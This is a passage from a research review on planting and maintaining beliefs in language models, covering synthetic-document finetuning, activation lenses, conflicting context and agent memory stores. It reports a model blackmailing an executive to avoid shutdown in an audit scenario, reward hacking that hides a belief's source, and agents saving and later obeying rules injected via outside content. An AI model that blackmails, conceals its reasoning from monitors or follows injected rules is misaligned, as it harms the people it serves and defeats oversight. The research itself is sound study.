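The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also mattered. The team compared 6 × 10⁻⁵ with rates two and four times as high. With the fact in the tag, all three gave the same belief rate within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level only at 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the team used that learning rate.

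After this training, the model still sometimes introduced a fact with "the provided facts state" before using it. The last stage was reinforcement learning. For each question about a tagged false fact, the model wrote eight responses. A second model read each response, including its reasoning, and scored it 1 if it acted on the fact and never named the tag or the system prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. The training data still included ordinary instructions, and the model was rewarded for matching the original model's answers to them.

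### Results on facts the model never saw

On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1.

Sutradhar and Roger plot two rates. One counts all responses that act on the fact, and the stricter one excludes those that cite the prompt. They don't specify which rate the 0.65 and 0.86 refer to. They report a stricter rate of about 0.54 at 100 facts and 0.76 at 4,000. The held-out facts come from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the stricter rate rose from about 0.16 to about 0.6 over the same range.

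In a separate experiment, the researchers kept 40 training facts and varied the number of documents for each.

| Documents per fact | None (original model) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the fact | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Acts on it without citing the prompt | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Going from 100 documents per fact to 500 adds very little, so a fixed number of documents is better spread over more facts. The two experiments together support this. With 40 facts and 500 documents each (20,000 in total), the strict rate was 0.32, while with 100 facts and 100 documents each (10,000 in total), it was about 0.54. The comparison is only rough because the test facts and training details differed.

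When the method works, the model presents the contents of the tag as a memory. When told in the tag that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, Qwen3-8B wrote "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" and calculated that the company was 28 years old. On causal-implications questions and Fermi estimates, it acted on most classes of fact nearly as often as models trained with SDF on that one fact. On downstream tasks, it cited the prompt much more often than the SDF models did.

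Events after the training cutoff were a weak point on all of these tests, even though the model has no knowledge that contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no memory of that period, so it attributes the fact to the prompt, the only possible source.

In an even harder test, the researchers asked the model whether a tagged fact was accurate, then pushed back twice by saying that reliable sources contradict it. The original model kept affirming the fact in 0.6% of conversations, the prompt-conditioned model in 47%, and the model with reinforcement learning in 55%. Models that had learned the single fact through SDF did better than all three. They also did best in every class of claim when the question itself assumed the truth.

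The method may not suit larger models either. Qwen3.6-27B mostly learned to follow the tag. It acted on about 90% of facts after training on 1,000 or more, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never rose above 0.2.

### Reading the activations with the Jacobian lens

A model that repeats something it represents as false might carry traces of words like "wrong" in its activations, even if they never appear in its answer. The Jacobian lens is a tool for reading out such words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which introduced it, defines a matrix for each layer ℓ:

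J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the former would change the latter. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts leaves the typical effect, apart from any particular context. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's own output step:

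lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of 50 English and Chinese words for falsity and confusion. They averaged over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. These are the counts at the point where the model has just finished reading the tag:

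| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | The fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | Other models' false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model treats a false fact in the tag the same way as a true one. Refitting the lens on each trained model gave the same result, so training hadn't just moved the information to where the original lens couldn't detect it.

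Part of the drop is unrelated to the tag, though. For a set of simple false statements placed in the system prompt without it, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Training seems to have made the model flag falsehoods in its system prompt less in general. The count also did not predict which facts the prompt-conditioned model would defend under push-back (rank correlation 0.03). After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so the model more often gave up facts with a higher count.

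The lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token word. Its developers worked mainly with large production models, so they don't know how well their findings carry over to small ones. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) provides some independent evidence that the lens can work on a smaller model. In this study of the 7-billion-weight model Minerva-7B, the lens found the true answer in the activations for 25 of 29 questions that the model had answered wrongly.

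Well-practised computations can bypass the representations that the lens reads. This is a more awkward problem for Sutradhar and Roger's use of it, because their model was trained to follow the tag on half a million rows. A low count is therefore decent evidence that the model isn't deliberating about whether the fact is false, but weaker evidence that nothing in the model marks it as false.

### Optimising a measure of belief

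The reward for using a fact without citing the prompt is almost the same as the belief rate that Sutradhar and Roger use to judge success. A model can earn the same score by treating the fact as known, or by going along with it as before and not saying where it came from. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the general worry that optimising a model's written reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

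Several of the team's early runs went wrong in this way. One reward gave some credit for indirect references to the prompt. Belief reached 0.95, but 78% to 93% of the responses that agreed with the fact on direct questions still cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model almost stopped reasoning and scored 1.0, but a model that writes no reasoning has far fewer chances to cite its source. The researchers also tried penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, the usual remedy for such drift, but this kept the model from adopting the belief at all.

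The final version did better on the claims from public datasets, where strict belief rates rose from about 0.55 to at least 0.74. That gain isn't persuasive on its own, because the model improved only modestly under push-back and did slightly worse than before on questions that assume the truth. The lens adds little evidence here, because the falsity count was already close to zero before reinforcement learning began. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model citing its source less. A team that trains against one measure of belief should keep another out of training, and push-back is a good candidate because leaving out the source doesn't help the model pass it.

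Sutradhar and Roger also tested the method in an alignment audit, the use they had built it for. In the scenario, which was already known, an email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair in the inbox. Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 50% of runs before training with prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning, and in 14% afterwards, even with no fact in the tag. This is a problem because an auditor wants to change what the model believes without changing its conduct.

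A tagged fact stating that the deployment was real made no clear difference to the blackmail rate, which was 7% with the fact and 11% without it. The trained model rarely remarked that the scenario might be a test, so there was little suspicion to remove. The researchers then gave the model a goal of putting results before ethics. The goal raised the blackmail rate from 18% to 38% when it was an ordinary sentence in the system prompt, but only to 23% when it was in the tag. The tag may have had so little effect because the fact bank covers subjects such as films, geography and physics, but not the model's own circumstances.

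## How later context strengthens, shifts or overrides a belief

An agent soon encounters other information that may conflict with a claim in its prompt. For example, an agent whose instructions give 450°F for baking cakes may open a recipe that gives 350°F, the temperature it also learned in pretraining. It may then use 450°F, return to 350°F, or report the conflict. It may also explain the conflict away, for instance by deciding that the recipe contains a typo.

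### The prompt against the weights

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works. Each question came after one sentence asserting a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In a second version, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn. A third version used 100 of the questions, with instructions that named the source to use. The table shows the share of answers that matched the false sentence.

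| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time, so the instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. However, the "own knowledge" prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so part of its effect may come from the warning.

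For GPT-5.5 and Claude, an earlier answer protected prior knowledge mainly when it appeared as the model's own turn. When the user's message reported the answer instead ("You said..."), GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98% of the time and Claude 94%. For Llama, a reported answer worked about as well as the model's own turn, with the false sentence followed 70% and 73% of the time, respectively. After giving its own answer, Claude switched more often on questions about obscure subjects (95%) than on those about well-known ones (72%). These rates overstate how often the false sentence overrode correct knowledge, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document.

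A passage that contradicts a model's belief is harder for the model to ignore when it is plausible. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, identified answers that each model gave consistently, then wrote passages that agreed with them, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. For a question about the origin of the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible explanation was the planet's gravity and the absurd one was a dance party. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, it gave its usual answer 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one.

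GPT-5.2 also did worse on the opposite task, where it had to rely only on the passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The conflict had almost no effect on copying a sentence from the passage. A developer who tests an injected claim only by having the agent extract it from the prompt will therefore miss most of the difficulty.

Models often fail to report a conflict even when both sides are in their context. Sun and colleagues gave each model two contradictory passages and counted an answer as fully correct only if it acknowledged both. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was absurd.

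The same conflict can distort scoring when a model judges whether an agent believes a false claim. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to check whether an answer matched a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache. The answer matched, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

### One text against another

When a model has no memory of a subject, naming the sources of two conflicting texts can determine which one it favors. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about an invented person, building or event. They measured how much adding source names to the tables changed the probability of each answer. Eleven models favored information from both government agencies and newspapers over information from private individuals and social media users.

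Repetition overturned this ranking. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, answers moved towards it by about 30 percentage points on average. Identical tables from two users moved answers by 34 points, but a single table attributed to both users moved them by only 6. The models were mostly responding to repeated text, not to the number of users. An instruction to disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking.

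These models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so an agent that compares its sources might do better. Still, a claim could become more persuasive when it appears in several search results or retrieved notes, even if all the copies come from the same source.

### Long discussions and long reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether a long session changes what a model says and does. They asked the model a question, gave it an activity, then asked the question again with the accumulated text in context.

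Two of the activities were debate and persuasion. In debate, two models took opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's position with a set technique, such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy. The questions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety-related requests that one model accepted and another refused.

The other two activities had no persuasive aim. The model either read up to 80,000 words of political and historical writing or researched such topics on the web. It then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

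The main measure was a choice between two opposing statements. The percentages are best read as the share of these choices that changed sides, not as a drop in confidence, so GPT-5's 54.7% after debate means that just over half of its answers flipped. On a separate agreement scale from 0 to 100, its answers moved an average of 29.2 points away from its starting side.

The researchers tested actions with tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. For example, a model that supports veganism might choose a vegan restaurant. GPT-5-mini judged which side each action reflected. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of stated answers that changed, and the second is the percentage of actions that changed.

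| Activity | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 / 40.6 | 24.9 / 40.0 | Not tested |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7 / 43.3 | 27.2 / 37.8 | Not tested |
| Reading | 13.5 / 10.1 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 27.2 / 23.3 |
| Web research | 1.7 / 9.9 | 10.6 / 14.9 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

Stated answers and actions often changed at different rates. After web research, GPT-5 changed almost none of its stated answers but about a tenth of its actions. During persuasion, stated answers shifted in the first few rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Even where the two rates are close, answers and actions may have changed on different questions.

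The main comparison has no control in which the model does something irrelevant before the second question, so some flips may be ordinary inconsistency. GPT-5's 1.7% flip rate after web research suggests this noise is small for political questions. It could be larger for the safety requests, which the researchers chose because models disagreed about them. Opinions and borderline refusals may also be easier to shift than a well-known fact, such as the temperature for baking a cake.

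Reading seems to shift a model's beliefs through more than the facts in the text. In a smaller test on ten survey topics, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each topic, but this didn't consistently reduce the shift in either model tested, Grok 4 or DeepSeek V3.1.

### Defending a false belief about the request

A model can also be wrong about what the user has just asked for, and in one experiment warnings almost never corrected the mistake. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write haikus. While each model read the prompt, Ou altered its activations to represent a different topic. For example, the prompt might ask for a haiku about a cellphone while the activations represented "quark", a word that appeared nowhere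 in the text.

Ou tested eight pairs of topics and had the models quote their request back word for word. When the prompt contained no warning, they quoted the false topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four models finished their haikus reliably enough to score, giving 96 samples for each kind of prompt. The remaining samples in each row of the table either mentioned neither topic or had no haiku.

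| Warning in the same prompt | False topic only | Both topics | True topic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Something is off | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Re-read and check the subject | 77% | 13% | 4% |
| The true topic, by name | 92% | 5% | 3% |

The warnings themselves were clear enough. When Ou put the false topic in the prompt as an ordinary request instead of altering the activations, the warning that named the other topic changed R1-Qwen-7B's haiku in six of eight cases.

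Some models explained the conflict by inventing earlier events. Across 72 reasoning traces that R1-Qwen-7B wrote after a warning, 29% described something the user hadn't done, such as making a mistake or changing the request. The share rose from 8% after the vague warning to 46% after the one that named the true topic. The other traces kept the false topic without inventing an explanation. Invention can be hard to distinguish from misreading, and a human coder agreed with the judge model on 21 of the 24 traces that both labelled.

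The model's attention did not predict the outcome. R1-Qwen-7B attended to the true topic two to three times as strongly as in a normal run, but it still wrote about the false topic when Ou blocked that attention.

A correction in the next turn partly worked. Ou used the same technique to inject three false instructions into R1-Qwen-7B: write in French, answer with a sonnet, or write no haiku. The general challenge "Are you sure that's what I asked?" changed none of the outputs. A specific correction fixed all three outputs, but in its reasoning the model still treated the false instruction as real and the correction as a change of mind. Ou reports only one representative sample for each case. If the pattern holds more widely, a correct output after a correction is poor evidence that the agent has dropped the belief.

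### How an early instruction loses its effect

An instruction can lose its effect as a session grows, even when no later text contradicts it. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations with instructions about style or format, such as avoiding pronouns. When a single instruction appeared in the first turn, accuracy fell by 26% on average by the last turn. When three instructions were introduced one at a time, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single instruction but 40% when instructions accumulated. The software kept only part of any conversation that outgrew a model's context window, so some models may no longer have been able to see the first turn.

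Performance barely declined for several stronger models over shorter conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the models both answered the question and obeyed the earlier instruction 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures.

In most of those failures, the model still remembered the instruction. Zhu and Yuan copied each failed conversation up to the point of failure and asked the model to restate the instruction, which it did in 70 of the 79 cases (88.6%). In a further test at 50 turns, the other six models recalled every numerical limit but obeyed it only 79.2% of the time. All the failures in that test involved counting something within the response. An agent that can repeat a claim when asked may therefore still fail to apply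 it.

Whether an instruction forbids or requires something also affects how well a model keeps following it, though probably less neatly than the title of Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, suggests. In a simulated software-debugging session, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included a required incident number every time. Much of this contrast comes from that one ban. Compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, to 53%, but the model obeyed the other three prohibitions at least 87% of the time. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules of either kind.

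The amount of text in the context window predicted failure better than the number of turns. Gamage attributes the decay mainly to attention spread over more text, but also considers that requirements may last simply because each reply containing the incident number gives the model another example to copy. If so, a claim that an agent keeps using should last longer than one it read once and never mentioned.

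There is much less evidence on planted facts. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), two Qwen2.5-coder models didn't use a planted fact at first but used it in all five runs by turn 20. GPT-4o-mini never used it. A planted persona, by contrast, faded in the Qwen models and grew stronger in GPT-4o-mini. With five runs per condition, these results show only that a planted belief doesn't have to fade as a conversation continues.

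### What restating and correcting can restore

Restating an instruction often gets a model to follow it again. When Zhu and Yuan did this after a failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully in 53.2% of its 47 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 75% of its 12. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had been exceeding a word limit, and a reminder in the fourth turn immediately brought it back within the limit. The effect may be short-lived. Canaverde and colleagues found that replacing the old instruction with a new one returned accuracy to its first-turn level, but accuracy then fell faster than before.

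More specific corrections appear to work better. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Compared with no intervention, a general reminder to stay in character reduced the rate of drift by 22% to 27%, and repeating the full description reduced it by 35% to 38%. Corrections written for the specific behaviour that had slipped reduced the rate of drift by 87%. But the model that wrote these corrections saw scores on the same 18 questionnaire items used to measure drift, so part of the gain may come from fitting the corrections to those items. Intervening only after signs of drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

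Repetition can also strengthen a claim that is no longer correct. Zhu and Yuan tested a method that repeats the active instruction to the model before it answers. This step alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. When the user had changed the instruction but the reminder still contained the old version, models followed the old version in 74.3% of cases, and updating the reminder reduced this to zero.

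## Storing beliefs in external memory

A reminder maintains a claim only until the session ends. To use the claim in a later session, an agent has to write it to external memory, retrieve it and put it back into the context window. The agent can lose or distort the claim at any of these steps, and it may also retrieve a claim that is out of date.

### From conversation to memory and back

Suppose a baker tells an agent, "I think the test oven needs 450°F for cakes, but I haven't checked." In a typical memory system, the claim goes through eight steps:

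1. Capture: the software records the message.
2. Extraction: a model picks out what seems worth keeping and rewrites it, perhaps as "The test oven needs 450°F for cakes". Some systems summarise the whole session, and others keep the message word for word.
3. Storage: the software saves the text with metadata such as the date and the speaker.
4. Retrieval: in a later session, the software looks for notes related to the new request.
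5. Insertion: it adds the notes it finds to the context window.
6. Use: the model answers or acts on them.
7. Revision: if the baker later gives a different temperature, the system overwrites the old note, marks it as outdated or keeps both.
8. Deletion: the baker asks the agent to forget the claim.

In this example, the baker's doubt disappears at step 2. Later steps can't restore it unless the system also kept the original message.

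Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the update after each turn as

M′ = WRITE(M, W, u, a)

where M is the memory so far, W is the recent conversation, u is the user's message and a is the agent's reply. The old memory is an input to the new one, so an error in one write can carry over into the next.

An agent acts on a stored claim only if writing, retrieval and use all succeed:

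P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

If the three steps have invented success probabilities of 90%, 80% and 75%, the agent uses the claim only 54% of the time, even though each step looks fairly reliable. A better model can't raise this above 72%, which is the chance that the first two steps both succeed. A test that places the note directly in the prompt measures only the last step.

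### Four kinds of store

| Store | What it keeps | How the agent finds a claim | What happens to an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain files | Notes in a folder | Loads them at the start or opens a file | It stays until someone edits the line |
| Vector search (Mem0) | Short texts, each with a vector representing its meaning | Compares the request's vector with the stored ones | Both versions stay unless the system recognises the update |
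| Tiered memory (MemGPT) | A few notes in the context window and a larger archive outside | Moves notes between the tiers | The model edits it, but a copy may remain in another tier |
| Time-aware knowledge graph (Zep, Graphiti) | Facts as links between named things, with dates of validity | Searches the links | The system marks it as no longer valid and keeps it |

Vector search usually ranks notes by cosine similarity:

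similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the request's vector and m is the note's. For the question "What temperature do cakes need now?", a note with 350°F and a note with 450°F match about equally well, so the ranking between them is largely arbitrary.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem with real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete played for. On 468 test questions, ordinary vector search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Re-sorting the two closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but didn't reliably improve the answers. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, while Qwen2.5 14B's fell from 56% to 33%. Both models still received the old versions further down the list.

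Murshed then compared two stores that returned the same top result for every question. One kept all versions of each fact, and the other overwrote old ones. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Store and display | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All versions, no dates | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| Old versions overwritten, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| All versions, dates shown | 98.3% | 95.7% |
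| Old versions overwritten, dates shown | 98.3% | 97.2% |

Showing the dates is therefore nearly as good as overwriting, and much easier. It does require trustworthy dates, which this test had.

Overwriting requires the system to recognise that two statements are about the same fact. When later statements shortened the subject's name, a store that matched statements by similarity put the current version first 51% of the time, down from 86%. Matching names both when storing a statement and when reading the question raised this to 83%, without a list of known short names.

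Murshed also ran existing systems on 150 facts. Graphiti correctly marked most outdated facts, but its default search did not use these marks. Putting valid facts first raised the accuracy of answers from 59% to 89%. Mem0's accuracy was 72% in an older release that compared new memories with stored ones, and 63% in a newer release that had dropped this step. Developers therefore need to test the version they have installed rather than rely on a description of the design.

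Letting a model edit stored facts can also delete good ones. In Murshed's version of the ERASE method, a model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one. With GLM-4.6 as the editor, 98% of answers were correct. With Qwen2.5 14B, the method deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention.

Some updates are only implied. For example, a user who mentions moving house may never say that the old commute no longer applies. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 implied conflicts between old memories and new information, found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the update. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact. Checking for conflicts when writing to memory substantially improved performance.

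### How rewriting removes doubt and sources

Many memory systems consolidate conversations, rewriting them as short standalone facts. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether this makes weak claims look certain. In the main experiment, an agent grants access requests, refuses them or escalates them to a person. Alice has only "viewer" clearance, but a casual message claims she was recently promoted to admin.

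Mem0 and LangMem, another memory product, both stored the promotion as a fact without recording who had reported it. When using Mem0's record, the agent granted unauthorised access in 72% of requests on each of five models. The rate was identical because all five models relied on the record, so it reflected the mix of requests. Kwon then labelled the record as unverified.

| Store | Claim stored without its source | Unauthorised access despite the label, average of five models |
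|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 100% | 38% |
| LangMem | 100% | 37% |
| Word-for-word control | 0% | 17% |

Without the label, keeping the original message protected only Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other four models still granted 72% of requests.

These results are weaker evidence that memory stores remove doubt than the paper's title suggests. The messages were informal, but they stated the promotion as a fact, so they contained no explicit doubt to remove. A smaller test of Zep, using twelve invented people, is more direct. Zep never rewrote "probably an admin" as a fact, but it rewrote a rumour as a fact in 11 cases. It also dropped the speaker from all 12 attributed claims, although it kept the original messages alongside the new facts.

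Kwon also put differently worded claims directly in the prompt, without a memory system. When the prompt stated flatly that Alice was an admin, every model granted unauthorised access in 81% of requests. Attributing the claim to a user lowered the rate substantially only for Claude Haiku 4.5, to 47%, and attributing it to a forged official source made no difference. Adding "probably" reduced the rate to zero for both Claude models and to between 24% and 40% for the others. Adding that nobody had ever verified the record reduced it to 1% or less, but "reportedly" had no effect on four of the five models. Kwon's agent had no competing source, whereas the models in Schuster and colleagues' study had two tables that disagreed and favoured the official source.

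The same failure can happen without a false message. In another test, Alice had been an admin but had since lost the role. When the conversation included the change, Mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and the agent granted none of the 16 unauthorised requests. When the change happened in a session that the memory system never received, the agent granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Mem0's record included the date of the promotion, but this didn't prevent the error. Dates help a model choose between two versions of a fact, but they help much less when the model has only the old version.

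Kwon tested three other remedies:

- Telling the agent to distrust its memory stopped almost all wrong decisions, but the access agent then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct.
- Telling the extraction model to preserve doubt cut wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%. The agent could still act on claims that the speaker had made confidently.
- Giving the agent a staff directory to check eliminated wrong decisions in all three models tested. The directory was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date.

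The experiments are small and use constructed scenarios, but a separate team found a related problem with newer models. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise the later action. For example, a third party might report that the user lives in Seattle, which shouldn't be enough to change the user's profile. The team combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing systems, with seven models.

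In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory recorded a claim with more authority than its source allowed. Overall, this happened to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, while 8.2% kept their proper status and the models left out the remaining 74%. About two-thirds of the unauthorised claims that reached memory had therefore gained authority.

The team then gave agents the memories directly and measured what they did.

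| What the agent received | Acted on an unauthorised claim | Completed the authorised task |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the text and authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

A general warning made agents act less often in both cases, so it didn't help them tell the claims apart, whereas the authority labels did. These labels may have worked better than Kwon's "unverified" label because they specify what the agent may use a memory for, although the models and tasks also differed. The labels in this table were always correct. In a full pipeline, where a model had to predict them, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero and the agent still completed about 40% of authorised tasks.

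### Memories that affect unrelated answers

A true and current memory can still make an answer worse. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 questions, each with 4 to 16 short memories about the user in the system prompt. In 200 of the questions, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as schooling when the question was about health. Another 200 tested whether the user's stored beliefs biased an answer that should have been objective. The last 100 required the model to use a relevant memory.

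| Failure | Median | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated memory affects the answer | 53% | 4% (GPT-5.2) | 91% (Qwen3-235B Thinking) |
| The answer defers to the user's beliefs | 97.8% | 59% (GPT-5.2) | 100% (three models) |
| The model misses a relevant memory | 16.5% | 2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 59% (Llama 4 Maverick) |

The researchers searched for combinations of questions and memories that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. For the first two kinds of failure, they also generated three responses to each question and counted a failure if any of them was bad. If responses fail independently, a 22% failure rate per response would produce a 53% rate under this rule. Swapping memories at random between questions cut the rate of unrelated memories affecting answers by a factor of 2 to 12, so the memories themselves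 did matter.

Filtering memories before the model reads them reduces the influence of unrelated memories but makes the model miss relevant ones more often. A strict similarity threshold stopped unrelated memories from affecting answers and cut deference to the user's beliefs from 88% to 14%, but the models missed relevant memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. Using another model as the filter reduced the effect of unrelated memories from 50% to 31% and raised missed memories from 19% to 27%, but it barely changed deference.

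Prompting also helped somewhat. The most balanced prompt told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat the user's opinions as established fact. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test agents that use tools or plan over several steps, so how much harm a misplaced memory does in such agents is unknown.

### Instructions that persist from outside content

An agent may also save an instruction from a document or web page as if the user had chosen it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two stages. In the first session, the agent read outside content containing an unauthorised rule, and the researchers checked whether it saved the rule. They then removed the content and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session.

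The benchmark has 288 cases, and 192 of them place the rule in outside content. The researchers ran each case three times on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with two models from 2025. The last column of the table is the product of the first two rates.

| Agent and model | Saved the rule | Followed it later, if saved | Saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
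| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.4% | 49.5% |

OpenClaw with Gemini and Claude Code with GPT-5 have the same overall rate for different reasons. Claude Code saved the rule more often but was less likely to follow it after saving it. A team that measured only what reached memory would wrongly rank Claude Code with GPT-5 as the most vulnerable.

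The rates for saving the rule are probably much higher than in normal browsing, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention and the agent could get a second request if it hadn't saved the rule. The rates for following a saved rule are more informative about persistence. On average, in 56% of the cases where the agent had saved the rule, it followed it, finished the user's task and showed no unusual behaviour. A review that checks only whether the work is complete would miss these cases.

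Unrelated work in between weakened the effect only slightly. In a separate test with Claude Code, the share of saved rules that the agent followed fell from 70% to 60% after four unrelated sessions with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini. When a rule was labelled as applying to a different record, the rate at which the agent saved it fell by 20 percentage points, but the agent still followed about two-thirds of the mismatched rules it had saved.

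### Deleting a claim and its copies

When a memory system forgets a note, it often only makes the note harder to retrieve. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that forgetting is one of the least implemented parts of agent memory. The systems that do have it mostly lower the rank of old memories, so the right query can still find them. Other systems keep old versions on purpose. Kumiho, described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), hides outdated versions from normal searches but keeps them for audits. Keeping them is useful for corrections but doesn't satisfy a user who wants a claim erased.

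Deleting the original note may not remove a claim from an agent's memory, because the system may already have copied the claim into a summary. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent an invented secret, built a summary from its notes and then deleted the note containing the secret. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still revealed the secret in response to a single question about two-thirds of the time, but never in matched runs where it hadn't received the secret. The summary was just the notes joined together, so it still contained the full secret.

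In a second experiment, only separate parts of the secret survived, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Searching memory for the secret's exact text would have missed these parts.

The tested remedy is to record which notes each summary came from. When a user deletes a note, the system also removes every summary that used it and rebuilds them from the remaining notes. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, the deleted information could then no longer be recovered, but their source records were complete, which a production system may not achieve. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that rewriting the summary, deleting it or replacing it with a redaction marker worked equally well. Deleting only the original note left as much of its information in the summaries as deleting nothing.

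Natural requests to forget are much harder. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems on 135 requests, including requests to forget one fact, a whole category or everything from a certain period. A system passed a request only if it had stored the information, removed it, resisted attempts to extract it and kept unrelated memories. No system passed more than 1.5% of the requests with any of the three models tested. The systems either left information that simple attacks could extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

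### What to store with a claim

A developer can act on these results by storing more than the claim itself. The baker's claim might have this record:

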